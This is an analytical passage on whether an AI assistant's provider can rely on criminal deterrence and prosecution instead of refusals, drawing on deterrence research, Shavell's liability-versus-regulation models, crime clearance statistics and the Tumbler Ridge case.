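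It is especially hard to assess how much a small risk of being caught deters people. Tom Tyler's *Perceptual Deterrence* (2024) cites an estimate that a perceived risk below about 30% has little or no effect on behaviour. Mapping Ignorance's *Crime deterrence* (2017), a summary of Chalfin and McCrary's review, raises the possibility that when people think capture very unlikely, even a slight increase in the perceived chance could have a large effect, because people tend to overestimate rare events. If a burglar puts his risk at 6%, a slight increase would barely affect him on the first view but could deter him on the second.

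Tyler describes the average effect of perceived risk as weak. He cites a study of drug laws in which differences in people's estimates of the risk explained about 5% of the variation in drug use. Nagin nevertheless concluded in a 1998 review that the criminal justice system as a whole has a very substantial deterrent effect. Both conclusions can be right if nearly everyone expects some risk of punishment. Differences between their estimates may then explain little about who offends, even though crime would rise a great deal if the risk disappeared.

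Nagin calls the effect of the whole criminal justice system absolute deterrence, and the effect of a small change to it marginal deterrence. An assistant that relies on the law is relying on absolute deterrence, so evidence that longer sentences deter little additional crime does not show that its reliance is misplaced. Absolute deterrence is much harder to study than marginal deterrence because governments rarely abolish punishment or lose their entire police force.

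### Shame and respect for the law

In his 1998 review, Nagin concluded from surveys that official punishment deters mainly because people fear the stigma that comes with it. This helps explain why arrest matters so much, since the neighbours may hear about it long before a trial. It also means that punishment can deter less where a large share of a community has a criminal record, because having one is less shameful there. Nagin compares a record to Hester Prynne's scarlet letter in Hawthorne's novel, which could isolate her only because adultery was uncommon in her town.

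People with a criminal record may have less social standing to lose. *Encouraging Desistance from Crime* (Doleac, 2023) reports that half of those released from US prisons return within three years. Some return for breaking the terms of their release, so the figure is not an exact measure of new crimes. Still, many people who know firsthand what prison is like do not manage to stay out of it.

Some people obey the law because they think they should. Tyler argues that believing the law is legitimate influences people's behaviour more than fear of punishment does. By legitimate, he means that the authorities are entitled to make rules and people have a duty to follow them. People are more likely to believe this if the police and courts treat them fairly and explain their decisions. Tyler has spent much of his career developing this theory, though he cites later studies of courts, police and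 everyday laws that support it.

If Tyler is right, most people who ask about a lock would not break into a neighbour's house even if they were sure they wouldn't be caught. Their good behaviour is a reason to help them, but it is not evidence that the threat of arrest would deter the few who would break in.

### People whom punishment deters least

Tyler's review finds that deterrence works for economically motivated crimes such as residential burglary, but not for crimes committed in the heat of the moment or to express a feeling. Alcohol and drugs make emotional violence more likely. Someone in a rage does not calculate the expected penalty (p × f), although he may also be less likely to consult an assistant first. If he does ask, the delay might give him time to calm down, but the threat of punishment would contribute little.

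Terrorists often plan ahead, but Tyler concludes that calculations of what they stand to gain or lose do not usually drive or restrain them, and that traditional deterrence is not an effective way to end terrorism. He adds that the research is complex and not well developed. Under the deterrence model, even certain identification would not put off an attacker who expects to die, because he does not expect to live to be imprisoned.

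All five of Nagin's studies concerned people in the United States whom American authorities could arrest. A fraudster in another country may be impossible to arrest even after an investigator has found his name and address. If he can't be arrested, he can't be convicted, however good the detective work and however long the sentence would be. He may have to avoid travelling to certain countries, but that is a much smaller burden than prison.

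A hacker who works for his own government is even safer from arrest, because the police who could arrest him answer to his employer. If his colleagues admire what he does, shame does not restrain him either. He might fear retaliation against his country, but that is a matter of relations between states, which research on burglars and probationers does not help explain.

### From street crime to misuse of an assistant

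The evidence applies best when the assistant contributes only one part of an otherwise ordinary crime. A burglar who has learned to pick locks from an assistant still has to walk up to a house, where a neighbour or a passing patrol may see him. The studies of policing therefore apply to him almost directly, except for any advantage he gains from entering more quietly.

Findings about visible policing apply much less well to someone who uses an assistant to write fraudulent emails. He never passes a police officer on the way to his victims, so the sentinel effect, which Nagin considers the main source of deterrence from policing, is mostly missing. The Danish case suggests that fraud depends less on visible police than robbery does. Other things may have kept fraudsters in check, such as victims who knew them, or the police may never have deterred them much. A fraudster who writes to strangers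 under a false name has little reason to fear that his victims will identify him.

The provider's monitoring is the closest thing to a police patrol for an AI assistant's users. Like a probation office, a provider can observe some violations directly and respond quickly, as was the case when the threat of jail worked in New Jersey. But a probation office can ask a judge to jail someone, while a provider can usually only close an account. Monitoring also deters only users who know about it and think it works. If it rarely catches anyone, they may learn that from experience, as the British drivers did.

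Even for burglary, no study measures how many people who would misuse an answer decide not to because of the law, which is the number a developer needs. Researchers usually measure how crime changes when policing or punishment changes. In the earlier example, ten of the 10,000 people who asked about a lock planned to break in despite the law. The law may have deterred others before they ever planned a burglary, so they aren't among the ten. A developer who starts with those ten can therefore count as deterred only the ones who get the answer and then decide not to break in for fear of being caught.

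## Why severe and irreversible harms call for prevention

Relying on the threat of punishment makes more sense for some harms than for others. The economist Steven Shavell has spent much of his career studying when the law can wait until someone does wrong and when it has to stop them beforehand. He wrote mostly about accidents, pollution and ordinary crime. But an assistant that refuses a request is also trying to prevent harm, and much of his reasoning therefore applies to refusals too.

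### Before the act, after it, or after the harm

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) distinguishes between intervening before an act, after an act and after harm. Its examples are a fence that stops people from polluting a town's reservoir, a fine for a hotel that operates without sprinklers, even if it never catches fire, and tort law (the law of civil claims for injury and damage), which makes people pay for harm they have caused. The fence physically keeps people out, while fines and lawsuits rely on deterrence.

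Refusing to answer a question about locks is a form of prevention, like putting a fence around a reservoir. It acts before the burglary, and when it works, it stops even people who don't fear prison. But it is less complete than the fence, because a town can enclose the whole reservoir, while an assistant controls only one of many ways to learn about locks.

Whether to act early depends partly on who knows more about the danger. Shavell suggests that if officials can't tell whether a person carrying a gun will threaten anyone, it may be better to punish people who brandish guns than to stop everyone from carrying them. By the same reasoning, an assistant should usually answer a question about locks asked without context. A user who says he plans to enter a neighbour's house has done something more like brandishing a gun, and OpenAI's rule against helping people who reveal an illicit purpose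 applies to him.

Early intervention is also more attractive when penalties work badly, either because offenders are hard to identify or because no feasible penalty is heavy enough to deter them. The choice also depends on cost. Fencing off a body of water costs less than posting police all around it, but putting a police officer in every car to prevent bad driving would cost far too much.

Punishing the act itself is a compromise that helps when offenders have little money. Suppose an act is worth $50 to someone and has a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. The expected harm is $100, so he ought not to do it. If he pays only when harm occurs, the threat won't stop him unless he owns at least $500, because 10% of $500 is $50. If the authorities fine him every time he commits the act, he needs to own only $50 for the fine to deter him. Shavell uses similar reasoning to explain why the law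 punishes attempted crimes.

A provider does something comparable when it closes the account of a user who asks for help with a crime. It can do this before anyone is harmed, although the penalty is small.

### The fine that matches the harm

How heavy would a penalty have to be for the law to wait? Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, an encyclopedia entry, give the standard answer. Call the harm h, the chance of detection p and the fine f, so that the expected fine, as in Becker's model, is p × f. To make an offender take the whole harm into account, the expected fine has to equal the harm:

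p × f = h, so f = h / p

If the harm is $1,000 and the chance of detection is 25%, the fine should be $4,000. The offender pays it one time in four, so each offence costs him $1,000 on average. A fine of $1,000 would cost him $250 on average, so anyone who stood to gain $300 would go ahead. Jeremy Bentham had essentially worked this out by 1789.

With a fine of h / p, people still commit the act when they gain more from it than others lose. That makes sense for a factory that emits a little smoke while producing something valuable. Few people would want to allow burglary on the same terms, so for crimes h / p is better treated as a minimum.

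The authorities also have to pay for detection. Polinsky and Shavell show that when the state can choose how much to spend on catching people, the best policy leaves the expected fine somewhat below the harm. The last few people deterred by a full fine would have gained almost as much as others would have lost, so deterring them achieves very little, while the extra detection is expensive. Even an ideal system of fines would therefore let some harmful acts happen to save money. A developer can accept this when the harm is as limited as a stolen television.

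### Where no penalty is large enough

The formula stops working when h / p is more than the offender can pay. In that case, Polinsky and Shavell advise imposing the largest possible fine, which is the best the state can do with fines but may be far too small to deter the offender.

Suppose an attacker uses an assistant's answer to kill 100 people. If a developer values each life at $10 million, for illustration, and the chance of conviction is 50%, the fine should be $2 billion, which hardly anyone could pay. Prison can punish people beyond what they can pay, since those with no money can still lose their freedom, but nobody can serve more than one lifetime. An attacker who already expects to spend the rest of his life in prison for the first killing has nothing more to lose by killing the other 99 people.

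Polinsky and Shavell discuss a related problem under marginal deterrence, the use of heavier penalties for worse crimes to steer offenders towards lesser ones. A kidnapper has a reason to spare his victim if murder would add to his sentence. Once the penalty has reached its maximum, the state can still search harder for kidnappers who kill, but the chance of capture can't go above 100%, while the harm can grow without limit.

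This is a problem even if would-be mass murderers fear prison as much as burglars do, and some of them are among the people whom punishment deters least. Suppose 10,000 people ask the same question, ten of them mean to misuse the answer, and fear of arrest stops nine of those ten. Suppose also that the remaining one could not have succeeded without the answer. If he commits a burglary that costs $1,500, the harm comes to about 15 cents for each of the 9,990 honest people who asked. If he kills 100 people, and each death is valued at $10 million, the harm comes to about $100,000 for each honest person. Very few answers are worth that much to the people who get them, so deterrence that stops nine in ten misusers may be enough when the risk is burglary but is rarely enough when the risk is mass murder.

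A much smaller harm can exceed what the offender can pay if he owns little. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986), someone with $30,000 in assets treats a $100,000 liability the same as a $30,000 one, because he can't lose more than he has. He also has little reason to buy insurance, since 70% of the premium for full coverage would cover the $70,000 he would never have had to pay.

That article is about careless people, but the same reasoning applies to deliberate wrongdoers. Car thieves tend to have little wealth, as Shavell notes, and most car thefts go unpunished, so fines and damages alone would deter them very poorly. He gives this as a reason for using prison. A judgment-proof fraudster may still fear jail, but the prospect of a lawsuit adds almost nothing to that fear.

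### What the user knows and the assistant does not

Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) contains the best argument against refusing. Liability makes people pay for the harm they cause, while regulation requires precautions in advance. A refusal rule is more like regulation, since the provider sets it beforehand for everyone who sends the same words. Shavell identifies four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether the person responsible could pay for the harm, whether they would be sued at all, and what each system costs to run.

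The person who acts usually knows more about the risk than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability. A man who cuts down a tree in his garden knows far more than any official about whether it will land on his neighbour's garage. If he has to pay for the garage, he has a reason to use what he knows. Similarly, a tenant who asks an assistant for help getting into his home knows that he lives there, but the assistant doesn't. If the assistant refuses, the decision rests on its guess about people in general instead of on what the tenant knows.

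Shavell gives a numerical example of this trade-off in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). The harm people would do in an accident ranges from $10,000 to $100,000. Each person knows his own figure, but the regulator knows only the range. The best single rule makes everyone spend $86.12 on precautions, which is the right amount for someone who would do $55,000 of harm. Less dangerous people spend too much, and more dangerous people spend too little. Similarly, an assistant that treats everyone who asks about locks alike will be too strict with some people and too lenient with others.

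Under liability, each person chooses precautions to suit his own risk, but he skimps if he might escape a lawsuit or couldn't pay the full damages. Which system does better therefore depends on how well the courts can reach people:

| What each person owns | Chance of a lawsuit after harm | Better system if used alone | Best required spending if both apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 |
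| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 |

When people own $80,000 and nearly always face a lawsuit, the regulator can lower the required spending to $70, because only people who would do less than about $13,000 of harm would spend less than $70 without the requirement. When people own $60,000 and escape a lawsuit half the time, liability adds nothing, and the requirement goes back up to $86.12.

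This is close to a formal version of the argument for relying on the law. A provider can refuse less where courts and police work well, but not where they work badly. The allowance for legal deterrence is also fairly small, since even a 90% chance of a lawsuit lowers the requirement by less than a fifth. The numbers come from an invented example, but they give reason to doubt that an assistant could leave the whole problem to the courts.

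The comparison is imperfect because the people in Shavell's examples cause harm by accident. The man with the tree uses his knowledge to avoid the garage, whereas a burglar uses his to get into the house. The user's superior knowledge is therefore a strong reason to trust the honest majority, but it doesn't protect against a misuser who doesn't expect to pay for the harm.

Sometimes the assistant knows more than the user. A person cleaning a bathroom may not realise that two products give off a toxic gas when mixed. Shavell gives the example of an insecticide that the state knows is carcinogenic but the user does not, and he points out that telling people about a danger can make a ban unnecessary. An assistant can warn the user in a sentence, so for accidents a warning will usually be better than a refusal.

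Offenders' limited ability to pay favors prevention, for the reasons already given. So does their chance of escaping a lawsuit. Some offenders can't be found. Others can escape because the harm takes years to appear, or because it affects many people so slightly that nobody thinks it worth suing. A scam that takes $40 from each of 1,000 people does $40,000 of damage, but none of them has a good reason to hire a lawyer.

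Administrative cost is normally a reason to wait until harm occurs. Most dangerous behaviour never hurts anyone, and Shavell guesses that a system that tried to punish all of it would have at least a thousand times as many cases as tort law does. But an assistant already processes every request in order to answer it, so refusing some adds very little to the provider's costs. Refusals mainly hurt the 9,990 honest people, and Shavell's measure of social welfare would count their loss in full because it includes the benefits that people get from their activities. A provider that considered only its own running costs would refuse far too often.

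### Harms that money can undo

A harm can be severe but reversible, or irreversible but less severe. The two properties are easy to confuse because death is both extremely severe and irreversible. Suppose one person misuses an AI assistant to trick a company into transferring $50,000, another to publish an intimate image of a former partner, and a third to poison someone.

The fraud may be almost completely reversible. If the bank stops the transfer the next morning, the company loses a day's work. If the money has gone, an insurer may replace it, but that moves the loss to the insurer's other customers. Getting the money back from the fraudster depends on finding him before he spends it.

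The image is different even if its publication costs the victim no money. A court can order the former partner to delete it and pay damages, but it can't make other people forget what they saw, and it may never find every copy. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) explains why courts struggle to value losses like this. A court can work out the value of a wrecked car from the price of another one, but an irreplaceable family photo album has no market price and might mean a great deal to one person and little to another. Courts are therefore likely to set damages too high or too low, even when the defendant can pay them.

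The sum that makes sense for the victim may also differ from the sum that would deter the offender. People buy insurance to have money when they need it more, and some terrible losses, such as Shavell's example of the death of a child, create no special need for money. Courts tend to base damages for death on the person's lost earnings, so the payments for children and elderly people are low and deter too little. Shavell suggests adding a fine paid to the state, which would strengthen deterrence but do nothing for the person who died.

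If deterrence fails, a fraud victim may still get a refund, but nothing can be recovered after a poisoning. If banks and courts recovered 80% of the money lost to fraud on average, the company's expected loss would be $10,000 instead of $50,000. Reversible harms also leave more room for mistakes in the rules. A provider that finds it has been too generous with answers about invoices can change its policy while the early victims still have some hope of getting their money back.

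Irreversibility isn't a sufficient reason to refuse, though. Somebody could use instructions for formatting a memory card to permanently destroy another person's only holiday photographs, but it would still be silly to withhold those instructions from everyone. To justify refusal, the harm has to be serious as well as permanent, and the answer has to make it noticeably more likely.

### Helpers who can withhold their help

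If the offender can't pay and punishment comes too late, the law can impose liability on someone whose help he needs. Before a hotel can open, for instance, an architect may have to certify that it would survive an earthquake, and an architect who could be liable for a collapse has a good reason not to sign carelessly. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986), the best-known treatment of this approach, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties "who are able to disrupt misconduct" by withholding their cooperation. Kraakman was thinking mainly of lawyers and accountants whose clients commit fraud.

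*A History of Online Gatekeeping* (Zittrain, 2006) quotes Kraakman's four conditions for imposing such a duty. First, the misconduct must be serious, and practicable penalties must be unable to deter it. Second, gatekeepers must lack adequate reasons of their own to prevent it. Third, they must be able to stop it reliably, regardless of wrongdoers' preferences and market alternatives. Fourth, legal rules must be able to get gatekeepers to detect it at a reasonable cost. Kraakman also considered the burden on innocent people who deal with the gatekeeper.

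He asked when the law should force someone to act as a gatekeeper, whereas a provider can choose to be one. The conditions are still a good test of whether refusing is worthwhile.

Mass-casualty attacks clearly meet the condition about seriousness, and most burglaries don't. The condition about incentives is harder to judge. A provider has a reputation to protect, but the neighbour whose television is stolen isn't the customer who asked about the lock. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) argues that online platforms have too little reason to stop bad actors, partly because many of the victims are outside the platform's network and partly because platforms make money from users' engagement. The paper is about businesses such as Amazon and social media companies, but an AI provider that charges for use is in a somewhat similar position. Spier and Van Loo also think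 platforms can feasibly prevent much of the harm with automated monitoring.

Reliability is the hardest condition for an assistant to meet, because a user it refuses may find the same help elsewhere. Someone who wants to learn about locks can go to a library, which is no use to a client who needs an auditor's signature. Zittrain noticed a similar problem with file sharing. Courts could act against a central service, but by 2006 the newest software ran without one, so there was no intermediary to shut down. Similarly, when someone runs a model on their own computer, no provider can step in. Refusal is therefore most valuable where the assistant would add the most to what the user could do without it.

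An assistant can easily read every word of a request and still misjudge its purpose. Kraakman distinguished bouncers, who turn people away on simple grounds, from chaperones, who know their clients well enough to watch and influence what they do, and from whistleblowers, who alert the authorities. An accountant who has worked for a company for years can be a chaperone. An assistant answering a stranger's first question is closer to a bouncer, and bouncers inevitably turn away some people who meant no harm.

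### Car immobilisers and displaced crime

Criminologists have studied situational crime prevention, which means making a particular crime harder, riskier or less rewarding where it happens, without trying to reform the offender or increase the punishment. One of the best-measured examples is the engine immobiliser, a cheap device that prevents hot-wiring by stopping a car from starting without its key.

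The European Union required immobilisers in all new cars from October 1998. *The Engine Immobilizer* (van Ours and Vollaard, 2013) used Dutch records of car theft from 1995 to 2008 to estimate the effect. Manufacturers made the device standard in different models in different years, so the study could compare 24 models while adjusting for the model, the age of the car and the year. This helped separate the immobiliser's effect from other differences between newer and older cars. Having an immobiliser as standard cut a car's risk of theft by about 72%.

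The usual objection to this kind of prevention is that offenders switch to other targets, which criminologists call displacement, and some car thieves did. Theft of older cars without immobilisers rose by about 26%, although that estimate is imprecise. *New Car Security and Shifting Vehicle Theft Patterns in Australia* (Kriven and Ziersch, 2007) found a similar shift to older models. Van Ours and Vollaard saw no sign that thieves had switched to motorcycles, since motorcycle theft was also falling.

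They subtracted one figure from the other to get a net fall of 46%. The published version of their study, *The engine immobiliser* (2016), puts the fall at 40% and estimates that fitting 34 cars at €50 each, or €1,700 in all, prevented one theft. The subtraction is rough because the effect on total theft depends on how many cars have the device. If every car started with the same risk and the two effects stayed constant, total theft would fall by 23% with immobilisers in half of all cars and by 62% with them in nine-tenths. According to Russell Webster, a British Home Office study also found that, across countries, immobilisers made little difference while thieves could easily switch to unprotected cars, but theft dropped sharply once most cars had them.

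Thieves also looked for ways around the device. Some stole keys from jackets in restaurants or from changing rooms, and others could take the car on a truck. After about ten years, some learned to reprogram the car's electronics. All of this took more effort than hot-wiring, and reprogramming took technical knowledge that an occasional thief was unlikely to have.

If one assistant refuses a request, the user can reword it, try another assistant or plan a different crime. The Home Office result suggests that one cautious provider will achieve little, but that caution among most providers could achieve much more. Displacement is worse with information than with cars, because every burglar who finds an unguarded source can learn from it, whereas a thief can steal an old car only once. Refusal will still discourage people who give up easily, much as the immobiliser discouraged joyriders more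 than professionals.

Unlike refusal, the immobiliser also comes with a key for the owner, so it stops the thief and barely inconveniences anyone else. For an AI assistant, the closest equivalent is access for people whose identity or job the provider has checked, such as OpenAI's tiers for approved security defenders. That may suit a laboratory or a security company, but it would be a lot of trouble for a tenant who has locked himself out.

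Displacement is a weaker objection to preventing the gravest harms than to preventing car theft. A thief who steals an old car instead of a new one does nearly as much damage. Someone who gives up on making a biological weapon and attacks people with a knife instead may still kill, but will almost certainly kill far fewer people.

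## Whether a person who misuses an assistant can be traced and prosecuted

A provider that answers a request and leaves misuse to the law relies on the police to identify the misuser and on a court to convict him. Investigators may also link the crime to a conversation with the assistant, although a conviction doesn't always require that. If the police find the neighbour's television in a burglar's flat, a court can convict him without learning how he opened the door. The conversation matters more when his intent is disputed. The link also matters to the provider, which otherwise has little chance of learning that one of its answers contributed to a burglary.

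### From the harm to a suspect

Many crimes never reach the police. Victims reported about 48% of violent crimes in the United States in 2024, and only 24% of rapes and sexual assaults, according to federal survey figures cited by the New York City Council. Police solved 44% of the violent crimes they knew about that year. Multiplying the two rates for violent crime gives a rough estimate that police solved 21% of all violent crimes. The estimate is rough because the survey counts minor assaults that the police figure leaves out, but the true share must be well below 44%.

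Victims of online fraud may not notice for months, and someone who has lost $40 may not bother to report it. Police can partly make up for this by combining reports. In England and Wales, the National Fraud Intelligence Bureau links frauds that seem to have the same suspect and sends them to a police force as one package, which can contain hundreds of offences, according to the Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*. A loss too small to investigate alone can then become part of a large case if enough victims report it.

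Finding the offender is easiest when he has met the victim or walked past a camera. An online fraudster leaves different traces, such as an internet address, a phone number, the card that paid for a subscription and the bank account that received the money. Each can lead to a real person if somebody checked the account holder's identity when the account was opened, although a stolen card leads to its owner instead of the fraudster.

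These records also have to exist when investigators ask for them. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* cites a 2026 assessment by Europol, the European Union's police agency, which found that many jurisdictions don't require companies to retain data, so evidence can disappear before investigators get to it. For example, if a provider deletes conversations after 30 days and a company discovers a fraud on day 60, even a valid warrant can't recover the conversation. Europol also pointed to weak identity checks and to criminal markets that have moved from dark-web forums to encrypted platforms.

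### From the suspect to a conversation

Police usually identify a suspect first and then find the conversation. They may be able to read the chat history on the suspect's phone, or they can ask a court to make the provider hand it over. In October 2025, US prosecutors charged a man with starting the fire that grew into the Palisades Fire in Los Angeles. In announcing the charge, the Justice Department cited a question he had allegedly typed into ChatGPT about whether a person is at fault if their cigarettes start a fire. He pleaded not guilty. Prosecutors relied on phone location data to place him near the fire, and used the question to argue about what he was thinking.

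Starting with the conversation and looking for a suspect is much harder. If 10,000 people asked how to pick a common lock and one of them burgled a house, a list of everyone who asked is almost useless to a detective. Narrowing the list to the 20 who live in the same town as the victim would give the police a real lead, but they would be investigating 19 innocent people to find one burglar, who may have learned to pick locks from a library book instead.

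The provider's records also may not identify the person who misused the assistant. When a business builds its own service on a provider's model, the provider may know only which business sent the request, and investigators then depend on whatever records the business kept. When someone downloads a model and runs it at home, the provider has no log of its use. Any record is on his own computer, so it can help convict him only after the police have found him some other way.

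### How often police charge someone

Official figures measure solved crimes in two main ways. The Home Office's *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026* (2026) gives the share of recorded offences that have led to a charge or a court summons. American police report clearances, which normally mean an arrest but also cover "exceptional means", where police have identified the offender but can't arrest them, for example because they are dead. In 2025, American police cleared 47.4% of reported violent crimes and 17.4% of reported property crimes, according to the FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026).

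*Murders in 2025 Were Likely Solved at the Highest Rate This Century* (Asher, 2026) uses the FBI's monthly data to estimate a clearance rate of 66.5% for murder alone, up from about 50% in 2021 and 2022. The burglary clearance rate in the table comes from *Baltimore Police's 2025 Clearance Rates Beat National Averages*, which appeared before the FBI's 2025 figures. The current rate is probably somewhat higher, since Asher later reported that burglary clearances in 2025 were the highest in decades.

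| Offence | Place and period | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | United States, 2025 | 66.5% | Clearances (estimate) |
| Homicide | England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 61.5% | Charges so far |
| Shoplifting | England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 23.2% | Charges so far |
| Burglary | United States, before the 2025 figures | 14.4% | Clearances |
| Residential burglary | England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 5.0% | Charges so far |
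| Stalking and harassment | England and Wales, year to March 2026 | 4.5% | Charges so far |
| Fraud | England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 0.45% | Charges that year divided by frauds recorded that year |
| Computer misuse, such as hacking | England and Wales, year to March 2025 | 0.11% | Charges that year divided by offences recorded that year |

None of these figures is a conviction rate, and the American and British ones are not comparable. An arrest takes less evidence than a charge, so the gap between 14.4% and 5.0% for burglary doesn't show that American police are nearly three times as good at catching burglars. Asher mentions a similar problem with comparisons over time. Research by Philip Cook suggests that American police reported much higher murder clearance rates in the 1960s partly because they needed less evidence to arrest someone.

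The British homicide figure is also provisional, because police were still investigating 34.1% of the year's homicides when the Home Office published it. For homicides recorded in the year to March 2023, the charge rate rose from an initial 58.2% to 77.6% by the latest update, when only 7.9% of cases were still open. Someone who commits a homicide in England or Wales and is still alive will therefore probably be charged.

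Burglars are much more likely to escape prosecution. Police closed 72.4% of residential burglaries without identifying a suspect. The charge rate was slightly higher, at 5.9%, for burglaries of homes themselves, excluding separate buildings such as sheds. Not everyone who is charged is convicted, so the invented 6% chance of conviction in the earlier example was, if anything, too high for England and Wales.

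A persistent burglar is still fairly likely to be charged eventually. If each burglary carried a separate 5% chance of a charge, someone who committed 20 would have a 64% chance of facing at least one. At the fraud ratio of 0.45%, someone who committed 20 frauds would have only about a 9% chance.

Shoplifting has a fairly high charge rate for a theft, which the Home Office thinks may be because shops have cameras and staff sometimes detain the thief. So how easily an offender can be traced has little to do with how serious the crime is. Identifying the offender also doesn't always lead to a prosecution. Victims of stalking often know who is responsible, but police closed 66.3% of stalking and harassment cases because of difficulties with the evidence, which include cases where the victim did not support further action. Police may therefore know the name of a user who harasses a former partner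 and still not charge him.

### Why so little fraud leads to a charge

The fraud and computer misuse figures are a year older than the rest. The police moved to a new reporting system in December 2025, and the Home Office left fraud out of its 2026 publication. In the year to March 2025, there were 1,225,778 recorded frauds and 5,530 charges or summonses, about one for every 222 frauds. For computer misuse, there were 55,576 offences and 61 charges, about one for every 911 offences.

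These ratios are rough, because the Home Office can't yet link individual frauds to their outcomes, and some of the charges concern offences from earlier years. They also vary a lot: charges for computer misuse fell from 147 to 61 in a single year while recorded offences rose by 36%. But the count would have to be wrong by a factor of ten for a fraudster's risk of being charged to approach even a burglar's.

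Most fraud cases end before a detective sees them. The National Fraud Intelligence Bureau passes on only reports with a viable lead, and it referred offences equal to about 4% of recorded frauds to local forces. More than half of those went to London's Metropolitan Police, including one very large case. Of the frauds that police forces closed that year, about 13% ended in a charge, a higher rate than for burglary. This is expected, since the Bureau had already screened out the hopeless cases, and it suggests that fraudsters escape mainly because nobody can find a lead. According to the Home Office, leads are hard to find because many offenders work in gangs from other countries and anonymous online crimes leave no CCTV footage.

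American figures are less complete. The FBI counted 905,038 fraud offences in 2025, but its summary gives no clearance rate for them. TechTarget reports that the FBI also received more than a million cybercrime complaints that year, with losses of $20.87 billion. It also reports that federal courts sentenced only 2,590 people for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web between 2014 and 2021. That is about 324 people a year, but comparing this figure with the million complaints would exaggerate the problem, because the years differ, one offender can cause thousands of complaints and state courts convict people too.

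There isn't a good worldwide estimate of how often cybercrime leads to an arrest. The security company Orange Cyberdefense found 418 publicly announced police actions against cybercrime between 2021 and mid-2025, according to The Hacker News' *One view on the scattered fight against cybercrime* (2026). The company compiled the list because it knew of no public source that counted such actions systematically. The British ratio of about one charge per thousand recorded offences is therefore probably the best official guide, at least for hacking.

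### Offenders who never reach a court

Economists call an offender whom nobody brings to court a disappearing defendant. This is different from being judgment-proof, though writers on liability had often treated the two as equivalent. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Disappearing Defendants v. Judgment Proof Injurers*, point out that disappearing reduces a person's expected liability by a percentage, whereas a lack of money puts a ceiling on it. If p is the chance of reaching court, h the harm and A what the offender owns, his expected payment is

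p × h if he may disappear, and the smaller of h and A if he may not.

If he may disappear and also has limited money, his expected payment is p times the smaller of h and A. The table shows his expected payment if he has a one-in-four chance of reaching court, if he owns only $30,000, or if both are true.

| Harm | May disappear | Owns $30,000 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $250 | $1,000 | $250 |
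| $100,000 | $25,000 | $30,000 | $7,500 |

The usual remedy for defendants who may disappear is to raise damages to h / p, the harm divided by the probability of being held liable, but this doesn't deter someone who already can't pay more. The two problems also have different effects on how much harm a person chooses to do. Someone who may disappear still saves 25 cents on average for every dollar of harm he avoids, but someone with $30,000 who is about to do $100,000 of harm saves nothing by doing $50,000 instead, because either amount is more than he can pay.

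Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan studied accidents, and some of their results depend on how people spend money on safety, which isn't the main issue in crimes such as burglary. But their distinction between wrongdoers who can't be found and those who can't pay is useful to an assistant's developer. Better logs and identity checks raise p, the probability of being caught, but they don't make a poor fraudster any more able to pay.

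When p, the chance that an offender is made to pay, is small enough, the fine needed for deterrence becomes too large for most offenders to pay. If one fraud in 222 led to a payment, the fine for a $1,000 fraud would have to be about $222,000.

Some offenders are easy to identify but still can't be brought to court. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. By November the FBI had blamed North Korea, as The Record (November 2026) reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*. The hackers may never be punished, because North Korea won't hand over people who steal on its behalf. Knowing who was responsible may still help other exchanges watch for the stolen money.

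The security executive Ori Segal noted in The Jerusalem Post (November 2026) that the attackers had hijacked one of Binance's own AI tools for the theft, rather than misusing a public assistant. A provider's checks on its customers would not have identified the thieves, because they were using the victim's account.

### When the provider notices first

A provider sometimes sees signs of danger before any crime and must decide whether to tell the police. In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the ChatGPT account of a user in Canada for possible violent activity. Staff reviewed and banned the account but did not contact the police. In February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed eight people and injured about 25 in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before taking her own life, according to the police account in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting*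 (2026).

*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by the law firm Edelson, cites a Wall Street Journal report that about a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the activity and that some wanted to alert the police. OpenAI's policy at the time required "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president for global policy, wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not found credible and imminent planning.

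OpenAI had already loosened this standard in the months before the letter. Its reviewers now recognise that a user may be dangerous even if he never mentions a target, a method and a time, and experts in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the same account to the police if it found it today. She also promised a direct contact for Canadian police, regular reviews of the automated system's thresholds and better detection of banned users who come back. The killer had come back using a second account, which OpenAI discovered only after her name became public and then gave to the police.

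British Columbia has since sued OpenAI in California, alleging that the company failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). Whether a provider should be liable for not warning the police is a separate question from whether a warning would have worked. The police would have had eight months to act, but they would have needed legal grounds, and the published accounts don't make clear what action the conversations would have justified.

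Tumbler Ridge is a poor case for deterrence, however one judges OpenAI's conduct. Investigators identified the killer and her conversations, but nobody could prosecute her because she was dead. The prospect of a trial in 2026 could not have deterred her if she didn't expect to live to see it, though a referral in 2025 might have saved lives by prompting someone to visit her.

Lowering the threshold would produce many false alarms, because violent plans are rare and OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users. Suppose 50 people in 500 million are planning an attack, and a system flags 45 of them along with 0.01% of everyone else. It would flag about 50,000 harmless people, so only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct. Human reviewers can remove most of the errors. But novelists, angry teenagers and people with intrusive thoughts can write things that look alarming, and a police visit can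 be dangerous for someone in distress.

### Checking who the user is

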